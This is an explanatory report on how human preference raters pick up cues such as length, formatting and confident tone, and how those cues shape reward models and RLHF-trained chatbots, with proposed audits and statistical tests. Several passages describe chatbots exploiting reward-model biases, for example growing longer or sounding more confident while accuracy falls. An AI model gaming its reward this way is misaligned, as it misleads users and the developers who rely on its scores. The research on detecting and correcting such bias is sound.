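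Training a reward model on raters' written justifications would let those justifications influence the model directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained some models to write a justification before naming the better response, and another only to name it. The best model that wrote full justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the right response, while the one that only named the better response scored 90.0. Conventional reward models, which are trained to score each response, did better still. The researchers had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form justifications, and they warn that a larger or more structured set might give a different result. They also dropped the 7.6% of justifications that didn't plainly state which response was better, so a rater's phrasing already determined whether a justification could be used in training.

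### Cues in the responses

Raters can easily see which of two responses is longer, and length is often good evidence of quality because a user who wants a plan or an explanation needs a certain amount of detail. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs whose relative quality the researchers had set in advance, and they preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. The better outputs also tended to be longer. The researchers estimated, using an assumption about the effect of length, that about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was associated with length. The annotators may have judged by length, or they may have judged quality correctly and so picked the longer outputs. A reviewer who approves a rater's work faces the same uncertainty about how the rater judged.

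Length is a misleading cue when the extra words are padding or hide an omission. Longer responses are also harder to judge. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study of a large American school testing programme, reviews earlier work in which essay scorers agreed less about longer answers and scored shorter essays more accurately. A reviewer with only two minutes therefore has most reason to rely on appearance when the responses are long.

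Raters see formatting before they read a word. It is good evidence when it helps the user, as a heading for each day does in a travel plan, but headings can also make a thin answer look complete. Essay scoring is easier to test cleanly than chatbot responses because researchers can copy out the same words in a different form. *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment by Powers and colleagues in which scorers gave handwritten essays higher marks than word-processed versions. The typed versions looked shorter, and their mechanical errors stood out more. When the researchers warned scorers about this during training and double-spaced the typed essays, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

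In their own experiment with 157 essays, Wolfe and colleagues found that copies scored about a quarter of a point lower than originals on a six-point scale, whether the student had first typed the essay or written it by hand. Presentation clearly affected the marks, but scorers did not simply prefer one format.

A confident tone is harder to notice than a heading, and it may do more harm. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used hidden instructions to make language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or assertively. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the responses, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Together the groups covered 1,500 responses. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the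 true number of errors.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the response sounded more assertive. Excluding refusals, their estimate of the factual error rate was 5.3 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious responses, 16.2 points below for ordinary ones and 22.3 points below for assertive ones. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, although this may be because better answers sounded more confident.

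In a separate part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with specific errors in 900 responses. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request had much less effect. Annotators also agreed far more about refusals, which are obvious, than about factual errors, which can take work to find (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

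No reviewer commented on these annotators' choices, so they already had the habit of trusting confident answers. They all had a 100% approval rating from earlier tasks, which suggests that a good approval record does not screen out people with this habit. The researchers think that trained and properly rewarded annotators might do better. That depends on who trains them, since a reviewer who also trusts assertive answers too much will approve the mistake.

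An older case shows how far an easy check can spread. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Raters picked the best of four summaries, supplying 60,000 labels for each kind of text. The researchers told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. They even preferred the first three sentences of the original to the human-written summary, in 97% of Reddit comparisons and 89% of news comparisons.

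Copying is good evidence that a summary is accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they judged 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with six of each for the untrained model. But they also thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their explanation was that raters could work faster by checking mainly for copying, a shortcut that OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes as "if the summary copies, then select it."

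The researchers inferred this from the results without watching anyone work. Agreement rates on Reddit posts also fit the explanation. Two raters picked the same best summary 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. Chance would give 25%. The raters may therefore have shared a standard that the researchers did not. Scale AI tested the raters with gold items whose answers came from trusted raters, and if those trusted raters also favoured copying, the tests would have rewarded it. But saving time is enough to explain the habit, and the study contains no evidence that raters were trying to please a reviewer.

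### Having to explain the choice

Explaining a preference can make it worse, although projects ask for justifications partly so that raters will think harder. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed why they felt as they did about strawberry jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who did not. They found a similar effect when students chose college courses. They argued that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which then guide the choice. A rater who looks for reasons will find length and headings easy to put into words.

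Choosing jam is a matter of taste, however, whereas a rater can look up whether ibuprofen interacts with a blood pressure tablet. Having to explain the choice might prompt the rater to do so. It probably also matters whether raters write before or after they choose. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, and found that this exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. These raters had not yet made a choice, so they had nothing to defend. This fits Tetlock and colleagues' finding that people who had already given an opinion put their effort into justifying it.

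A justification written after the choice may also have little to do with how the rater chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses. On four of each person's trials, the page that asked for a justification presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an answer that explained how the name "morning star" passed from Venus to Lucifer. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

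The justifications for unnoticed swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing, so a reviewer could not have used either to tell them apart. Some of these justifications drew on the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so not everyone had simply forgotten what they picked. Wu also describes an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

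These results make it hard to trust the reasons raters give for their preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that only 5.9% of the justifications in their data discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and took this as a sign that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance. The guidance may have done so, but raters could also have responded to style and then written about substance, particularly if they knew that reviewers preferred such justifications.

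### How essay scorers respond to correction

Essay scorers have worked with rubrics, supervisors and gold items for decades, which makes them the closest comparison for preference raters. In Longreads' *Tales from the Essay Test-Scoring Business*, a scorer named Puthoff reads a concise, skilful essay about Martin Luther King Jr. as a leader. Under the rubric, longer essays with several sentences praising qualities such as honesty scored higher, and this one deserved a 2. Puthoff gave it a 3. A supervisor soon brought over a printout and said, "This really isn't a 3-style paper."

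The supervisor had a case, because a 3 for this essay would have been unfair to other students if they had received a 2 for equally brief ones. But Puthoff already knew what the rubric required and had overruled it because the essay was good. The correction could teach him to stop doing that. A scorer can therefore learn a cue from a supervisor who is applying the rules correctly, though a single anecdote can't show how often this happens.

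Scorers may also learn to avoid scores that could draw scrutiny. In a 2001 study of California's Golden State Examination, Hoskens and Wilson found that scorers drifted towards the mean, so that harsh and lenient scorers became more alike. The researchers had planned to compare scorers who received feedback with others who did not, but the comparison failed, so it is unclear whether feedback caused the drift. Scorers might have converged because they were learning the standard, or because a middling score was less likely to attract a supervisor's attention. Preference raters could avoid scrutiny in a similar way by calling one response "slightly better" whenever they might have to defend a stronger judgement.

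*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing for this kind of change, in which working conditions alter one rater's labels over time. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a fixed model, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The proportion stayed roughly constant, which is reassuring about gradual change, but this check would not reveal a cue that raters had learned during their initial training.

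The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from the American testing programme in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*. Its 1,329 scorers got feedback on practice answers and then had to pass a qualifying test. During live scoring, 5% of the answers were gold items scored by experts, and supervisors reread particular scorers' work to diagnose problems and give feedback. Across 644,670 scores on the gold items, the scorers' accuracy as a group did not change over time, although individuals varied from day to day.

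Accuracy also differed little between the 98 teams. If each supervisor had taught a personal taste, some teams should have moved further from the experts' scores than others. Earlier British research found larger differences, with teams accounting for 8–16% of the variation in accuracy. The American scorers marked short answers on a scale from 0 to 2, which leaves much less room for taste than a choice between two long chatbot responses. Also, if the experts shared a liking for a cue, scorers who followed it would have counted as accurate.

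### When feedback teaches the standard

Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, found that immediate feedback made newly trained scorers at ETS, an American testing organisation, more accurate. In two experiments, some scorers received feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, while others received none. The feedback was either a written explanation of the correct score or a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation.

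The source of the feedback may have helped. Attali combined scores and explanations from a group of scorers, so nobody was learning a single supervisor's taste. A list of a response's strengths and weaknesses also leaves less to guess than a general complaint. The experiments did not test these features separately, so they can't show which produced the gain.

In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (2019), Wendler, Leusner and colleagues interviewed 36 experienced ETS scorers by telephone. The scorers found feedback useful when it was immediate and concise and explained why a particular score was wrong. However, these were the scorers' own impressions, and a rater who wants approval would also find it useful to know exactly what the reviewer objects to.

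The content of the explanation therefore matters more than its speed. In the invented exchange, the reviewer could have replaced "not thorough enough" with "This answer doesn't tell the user to rinse the kettle afterwards, so the first cup of tea would taste of vinegar." That comment gives the rater no reason to favour length, and they could apply it on the next task to a long answer that leaves out a step. To write it, the reviewer also has to find the fault, not just notice that one answer is shorter.

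Raters also need to see cases where a cue fails. If every correction happens to favour the longer response, a rater can go on believing that longer responses are better, even when the reviewer's comments are specific. A few corrections in favour of a short answer would show the rater that this rule fails, provided that the reviewer can recognise those cases. Reviewers who trust confident answers as readily as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did will miss many of them, and faster or more frequent feedback would then teach raters the cue more effectively.

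## How learned cues reach the reward model

A reward model normally learns from the responses and labels alone, so it treats any regular pattern in the labels as a fact about the responses. If raters have learned to pick longer responses, the reward model will tend to score longer responses higher.

### What a cue does to the scores

Suppose raters pick the longer response on 20% of pairs without considering quality, and judge the other 80% carefully. When two responses are equally good, careful judgement picks each of them half the time. The longer one therefore wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the lead in score that matches any winning share P:

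r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A share of 60% gives the longer response a lead of 0.41 solely because of its length.

In a pair like the ibuprofen one, the shorter response is better, and careful judges choose it 80% of the time. This rater chooses it only when judging carefully, which happens 80% of the time, so its share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If the longer response is better, the cue raises its share instead.

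| Pair | Careful judgement only | Longer response picked by cue on 20% of pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equally good: longer response's share and lead | 50%, 0.00 | 60%, 0.41 |
| Shorter is better: shorter response's share and lead | 80%, 1.39 | 64%, 0.58 |
| Longer is better: longer response's share and lead | 80%, 1.39 | 84%, 1.66 |

The cue costs a good short response 0.81 points but gains a good long one only 0.27. The difference arises because the raters have also stopped judging quality on a fifth of the pairs. In the last two rows, the results match a quality gap that has shrunk from 1.39 to about 1.12, plus a bonus for length of about 0.54. (The equally good pair implies a bonus of 0.41, so no single bonus fits every pair exactly.)

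The better response still comes out ahead in this example, but it wouldn't if the two were close enough in quality. If careful judges would choose the shorter response 60% of the time, its share falls to 48% and the reward model ranks it below the longer one. The same reversal happens to any shorter response that careful judges would choose between 50% and 62.5% of the time. Raters probably rely on cues most when a pair is close, which would make reversals more common than they would be at a flat 20% rate.

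### Why adding raters may not help

Raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose half the raters fall back on the longer response on 20% of pairs, and the other half fall back on the shorter one equally often. Two equally good responses then each win half the time. The better, shorter response in the ibuprofen pair wins 74% of the time, for a lead of 1.05. The quirks weaken the evidence about quality without biasing it towards longer responses, and more labels will make the right order clearer.

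If the same reviewers have taught every rater to favour length, more labels make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. A majority vote can increase it. When five raters each independently have a 60% chance of picking the longer of two equally good responses, the majority picks it 68% of the time. This almost doubles the longer response's lead in log-odds, from 0.41 to 0.77.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) proved a more general version of this problem in *BA-DPO*. In their model, each rater adds a personal bias to the score of any response that has some attribute, such as length. The votes show how the raters' biases differ, if enough raters have judged the same pairs, but not how large the biases are on average. For example, three raters with biases of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 towards length would vote exactly like three raters with biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 if longer responses really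 were better by 0.4. Collecting more votes from these raters could not show which description is true.

They illustrated this with 60 simulated raters and a set of responses that each ended with a first name. The simulated raters favoured women's names and names associated with black Americans. All three groups of raters leaned the same way on gender, but one group of 20 leaned the other way on race, so the votes on race partly cancelled. When two responses differed only in the name, the favoured name won about 67% of the time, whereas the average bias alone would have suggested about 76%.

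Ferrara and colleagues added a separate bias term for each rater and recovered the individual biases with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 to the true values. They still had to choose how much of the shared preference to treat as bias, because the ratings alone couldn't show this. By default, they kept the chatbot's use of the names at its level before training. They suggest that a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased could supply the missing information. For the same reason, a vendor can't find a shared habit by comparing its raters only with one another.

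### How few labels it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour bold text or lists. They started with preference pairs that GPT-4 had scored and removed every pair containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that one used the format, and the label always favoured that one. They tested the reward model on 200 further matched pairs for each format. An unbiased model should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

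| Biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The starting dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is no more than about 500 pairs. At 12 minutes a task, one rater could label that many in 100 hours.

A rater who follows a cue would probably have less effect than the pairs Zhang and colleagues added. Those pairs differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the labels, and the researchers had removed the ordinary pairs in which a formatted response might have lost. In real data, a long or well-formatted response differs from the other response in many other ways, and careful raters sometimes reject it. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a cue from very few labels when nothing contradicts them, but it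 doesn't show what percentage of such labels would be safe in a normal dataset.

Errors that follow no cue can also make a reward model rely more on length. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from an Anthropic dataset after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in the smaller of two models, and the same effect in the larger model took 33%. Accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of training labels were reversed, which a developer could easily overlook.

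In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Even when half the labels were reversed, leaving no information about which response was better, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. The reversals were unrelated to length, so the model must already have had some tendency to use it, perhaps inherited from the model it was trained from. Careless raters and raters who follow a length cue could therefore both produce a reward model that favours length.

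It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the same number of labels on the clearest pairs changed its choice on 23%. If raters mainly use cues when they can't decide, the resulting errors will fall mostly on close pairs, where they change the model's choices more.

### How training enlarges a small lean

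Developers next train the chatbot to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies the starting odds between two responses by:

exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

In the invented case, the longer of two equally good responses scores 0.41 higher. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write either one before training. After training with β = 1, it will write the longer one 60% of the time, the same share as in the labels. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 69%. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in one of their training methods, it rises to 98%, or odds of about 58 to 1.

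Training enlarges differences in quality in the same way, which is why RLHF improves chatbots. But a chatbot can nearly always add another paragraph or a list, while it can't always find a better answer. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about formatting. Repeatedly generating and scoring new responses during training also gives the chatbot more chances to produce features that the reward model scores too highly. In their experiments, such methods increased bold text and lists more than training on a single fixed batch of responses did.

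The same effect appears with the simulated names, even without a separate reward model. Ferrara and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. In the race test, the favoured name had won 67% of otherwise identical pairs. After training, their smaller chatbot used names from the favoured group 99% of the time, up from 52%.

Ferrara and colleagues found less uniform effects when they used real preferences from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 human annotators made 30,847 judgements. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a small chatbot and from 310 to 378 in a larger one. Annotators favoured formatted responses almost exactly as strongly, but the share of formatted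 answers barely changed. In the small chatbot it rose from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. The strength of annotators' preference for a feature is therefore not enough to predict how much the chatbot's behaviour will change.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the growth in answer length in three datasets. In one of these, WebGPT, which contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, people had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. But when the researchers generated eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score averaged 0.72. Training then lengthened the chatbot's answers from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the total gain in score remained.

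The jump from 55.7% to 0.72 seems to come from how the reward model learned. It made little progress on most pairs, and its confident predictions, including many of the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer. Length was easier to learn than whatever else had guided people's choices.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained chatbot 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the real reward model. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but they did not simply pick the longest answers, since the formula also beat a method that sampled eight answers and kept the longest. The models studied were small by current standards, and the result is best read as a warning that a reward model of that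 period might have learned little beyond length.

A developer who watches only the reward model's scores may miss these effects. When Wu used a reward model trained with half its labels reversed to select the best of up to 64 responses, its scores rose with the number of responses. But according to a model trained on the original labels, the selected responses were no better than random ones.

### Correcting the model after labelling

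Since length is easy to measure, developers have tried to remove its influence without paying for new labels. The simplest approach is to balance the data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing worked much better on answers to technical questions, where the model apparently had something besides length to learn. It led to shorter answers there, and simulated judges preferred them.

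Deleting suspect pairs can be just as harmful. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their data to remove every response with bold text or lists, and the resulting reward model did worse on standard tests. It worked better to train the model to score formatting and quality separately, then use only the quality score. In their best version, bold text and lists each won close to half of the matched pairs, with little or no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

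Other methods adjust the scores of a finished reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate how scores change with length and subtract that effect. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this method on a benchmark that separates pairs by whether the more stylish response is better or worse. With one reward model, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the more stylish response was worse, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where it was better. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

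Shinoda and colleagues' own method suppresses the small share of a model's internal units whose activity most closely follows length, formatting and similar features. It largely avoided that trade-off but had a much smaller effect. For the same reward model, accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was better rose from 77.9% to 78.0%.

Some recent reward models penalise length too much. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and then lengthened the correct answer from about 171 words to 477. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for length, chose it less often, and so sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Correcting the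 models' internal activity reduced both biases. The right correction is easier to identify for mathematics, where the answer is known, than for a request for advice.

Longer answers can also contain more of the information users want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 to compare different versions of a chatbot's answers. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals, as did answers filled with unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. GPT-4 was therefore rewarding added information more than length itself, though human raters may behave differently. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, proposed an adaptive correction that does not treat all length as bias, and reported less needless verbosity and better responses.

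Removing one cue can also make another more important. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a chatbot with and without a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

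A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. Human raters may contribute to that tendency, since crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed more errors in assertive responses. A developer who corrects only for length could end up with a chatbot that exploits another rater habit.

Standard tests of reward models may not show whether a correction succeeded or shifted the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish the two, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The developer also has to examine what the chatbot writes after training with the corrected reward model, and measure features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough of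 this evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

They also retested Huang and colleagues' method. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the comparison that matters for choosing between them, all four newer reward models now penalised length. In three of them, the link between length and score was stronger than before.

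Even a perfect correction for length would not fully repair the labels in the invented case. Subtracting the bonus of 0.54 would restore the balance between long and short responses, but the quality gap would still be 1.12 instead of 1.39, because raters never judged quality on a fifth of the pairs. The developer would also need to know that 0.54 was the right amount to subtract, and Ferrara and colleagues' proof implies that the developer can't determine this from the votes alone.

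### Other reasons for a preference for length

Honest raters could also produce a preference for longer responses if longer responses are better more often than not, so none of this shows that reviewers caused it. The reward model could still learn to use length as a shortcut, even though all the raters' labels would be correct. This is a realistic possibility because the better outputs in *JudgmentBench* tended to be longer.

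People also favour longer responses when nobody audits their choices. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers with no reviewer to satisfy. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones. Users may have wanted the extra information, or they may have been impressed by answers that looked thorough. If raters share that taste, the reward model is learning something true about what users like, though not necessarily about what serves them well.

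The effects of time pressure are harder to separate from those of audits because time pressure affects both raters and reviewers. A rater with too little time may choose the longer response just to finish, as OpenAI's early raters seem to have done with copied summaries, and the reviewer may approve it for the same reason. Giving raters more time might reduce the preference for length, but so might giving reviewers more time, since they could catch more cases where length is misleading.

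The preference for longer responses varies too much in size between datasets to identify a cause. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length in human data, and length alone could not separate chosen responses from rejected ones. This result is closer to the 55.7% in WebGPT than to the 73% in MultiPref, but the MultiPref figure covers only pairs with a large difference in length.

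Much of the preference for longer answers probably comes from the information they contain and a general taste for answers that look thorough, since unreviewed users clearly show it too. It is uncertain whether audits strengthen or weaken this preference on average. Reviewers who enforced NVIDIA's rule against unnecessary verbosity, for example, would push raters towards shorter answers.

No study described here measures how much of the length preference comes from audits. Singhal and colleagues did not vary how raters were reviewed, Wu reversed labels at random, and Zhang and colleagues started with labels from GPT-4. Unusually for a public dataset, MultiPref records which annotator made each judgement, but Ferrara and colleagues used it to test whether models learn a bias that annotators share and did not investigate the source of that bias.

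To measure that share, a vendor could randomly assign raters to work without individual review or under reviewers with different known tastes. All groups would need the same pairs, pay and time limits, and the vendor would have to record each rater's earlier verdicts. A separate panel of careful judges, who couldn't see the raters' choices, could identify pairs of equal quality. Suppose unreviewed raters picked the longer response in 55% of those pairs and reviewed raters in 60%. The leads would be 0.20 and 0.41 in log-odds, so review would account for about half of the reviewed group's preference for length. The developer would then have to train a reward model and a chatbot on each group's labels to see how much of the difference carried over, since MultiPref's annotators strongly favoured formatting but the chatbots hardly used more of it.

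## How to test whether raters are following cues

A vendor can learn a good deal from records it already keeps before it runs a trial on that scale. It can wait to use random assignment until those records give it a reason for concern. Every test needs some experts who judge pairs blind, without seeing the rater's choice, the justification or the reviewer's verdict.

### Compare approval with expert agreement

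The simplest test is to check whether raters' approval rate and their agreement with experts rise together. Each month the team asks experts to label a random sample of rated pairs, including pairs that no reviewer checked. It then plots the share of work that reviewers approved and the share of raters' labels that match the experts'. If approval rises from 78% to 88% while agreement with the experts stays at 70%, raters may have become better at satisfying reviewers without becoming better at choosing responses.

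*The effects of feedback on observer reliability* describes an experiment in which people worked in pairs, recording behaviour with a coding system. When pairs learned only how often the two partners agreed, their agreement with each other rose, but their agreement with a reference coding fell. Pairs who also learned how well they matched the reference improved on both measures. The partners were not one another's reviewers, so the experiment is weak evidence about the wish for approval, but it shows that people can come to agree more while their work gets less accurate.

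Agreement with expert labels can look flat because the sample is small. With 200 expert-labelled pairs a month and agreement of about 70%, a change between two months has a margin of error of plus or minus nine points. Reducing that to three points would take about 1,800 pairs a month, so most teams would do better to pool several months. Agreement can also be flat because it has no room to rise, since even OpenAI's researchers often disagreed with one another about summaries.

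Approval can also rise for innocent reasons. Raters may have learned to fill in the form properly, which is an improvement even though it doesn't affect which response they choose. Reviewers may have become more lenient, or a new guideline may have removed a common reason for rejection. Harder prompts can hold agreement down while raters improve. To check for these changes, the team can slip some old work back into the reviewers' queue and draw part of each month's sample from a fixed pool of pairs. If reviewers now approve work they once rejected, their standards have changed.

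A label can differ from an expert's without being a mistake. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in an Anthropic dataset with the preferences of eight reward models, then asked three people to relabel 160 of the pairs. Where the original label conflicted with all eight models and at least two of the three people, 64% of the cases were labelling mistakes. Where the three people disagreed among themselves, only 2% were mistakes, and nearly all the rest came from differences in taste, criteria or thresholds.

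A team could therefore count only the pairs on which its experts agree. That would make the graph easier to trust but leave out many close pairs, where raters probably rely on cues most. If the experts share the raters' preference for long answers, both lines will rise together and the graph won't show the bias.

### Estimate how strongly each cue sways a rater

The graph doesn't identify the cue. To find it, the team can fit a formula to each rater's choices:

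ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × Q + b × L + c × F

P is the probability that the rater picks response A over response B. Q is how much better the experts think A is. L is the base-2 logarithm of A's length divided by B's, so it equals 1 when A is twice as long and −1 when A is half as long. F is the difference in formatting, such as the number of headings and list items. The coefficient b measures how strongly length sways the rater when the experts see no difference in quality. When one of two equally good responses is twice as long, the rater picks the longer one 57% of the time if b is 0.3 and 65% of the time if b is 0.6.

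The size of b in a single month is weak evidence about the effect of audits, because people favour longer responses even when nobody reviews their work. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always preferring the longer response reproduces about 57% of the human labels in two public datasets. Changes in b over time and differences in b between groups of raters are more informative.

Including Q also helps to reveal a bias that all the raters share. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes alone can't reveal such a bias. With expert ratings in the formula, b measures how much more a rater favours length than the experts do. Where expert ratings are scarce, the team should give different reviewers' raters some of the same pairs. If one reviewer's raters see only medical questions and another's see only coding questions, the team can't compare the two groups' biases on one scale from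 the votes alone.

Including both cues in the formula also matters. Long responses tend to have more headings, so a formula without F would attribute some of the effect of formatting to length. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only one of two biases in their method, it left the other in place and only partly removed the specified one.

A single rater's coefficient is noisy. If responses typically differ in length by a factor of two, 100 labels give b a standard error of at least 0.2, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 between two months could easily be chance. The team should usually track groups of raters and check that no single rater produces the result. In *JudgmentBench*, leaving out each annotator in turn moved the overall preference for the better outputs only between 66.1% and 67.5%.

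Coarse expert ratings can make honest raters appear to be following length as a cue. If experts score quality only as "better", "same" or "worse", the length coefficient absorbs any real advantage of longer responses that those scores miss. A change in the prompts can have the same effect, because longer responses are more useful for travel plans than for yes-or-no questions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes controls for testing a different hypothesis, that stressful working conditions make raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. It counts a drift in labels as support only if the drift remains after controlling for prompt topic, model version and rubric changes. It also recommends looking for sudden shifts around operational changes, and for raters who shift together. These checks would work equally well for learned cues. If b jumps for everyone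 on the day of a new guideline, the guideline is the likely cause, but if b rises for one rater after another, each time following a comment about thoroughness, feedback is a better explanation.

The framework is a proposal and has produced no results from raters. Its planned pilot would measure emotional style in three versions of a public language model. That could show whether the measures work, but not whether any rater's preferences had shifted.

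### Repeat some pairs to separate carelessness from cues

Careless raters and cue followers both disagree with experts. Showing raters the same pair twice helps tell them apart, because a careless rater will often give a different answer the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply methods from survey research to preference data, recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their costing, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

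A rater who always picks the longer response will pick it again when the same comparison is repeated, and so will look perfectly reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who consistently apply the wrong criterion. A team that dismissed its least consistent raters might therefore end up with a larger share of cue followers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, but this was in a different task, where people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on average.

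In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. These flips show how much a label can depend on who is in the pool, but they don't show that the new labels were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Show raters pairs in which the cue misleads

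In a cue-conflict pair, the cue favors the worse response, so a rater who follows it makes a visible mistake. A team can build such pairs by taking two responses, where experts agree on which is better, and padding the worse one with repetition or breaking it up with headings. For the ibuprofen question, the team could lengthen the answer that omits the warning by restating its advice in different words.

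Padding can accidentally improve a response, for instance by restating advice more clearly. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of software that scores translations, used a check that audits could adapt. To get pairs of translations that differed in length but not in quality, the researchers had two annotators judge each pair without labels showing which version was longer, and kept it only if both found the versions equal. This removed 92 of the 1,851 pairs that had already passed automatic checks. An audit should keep a cue-conflict pair only if both judges find the padded response worse.

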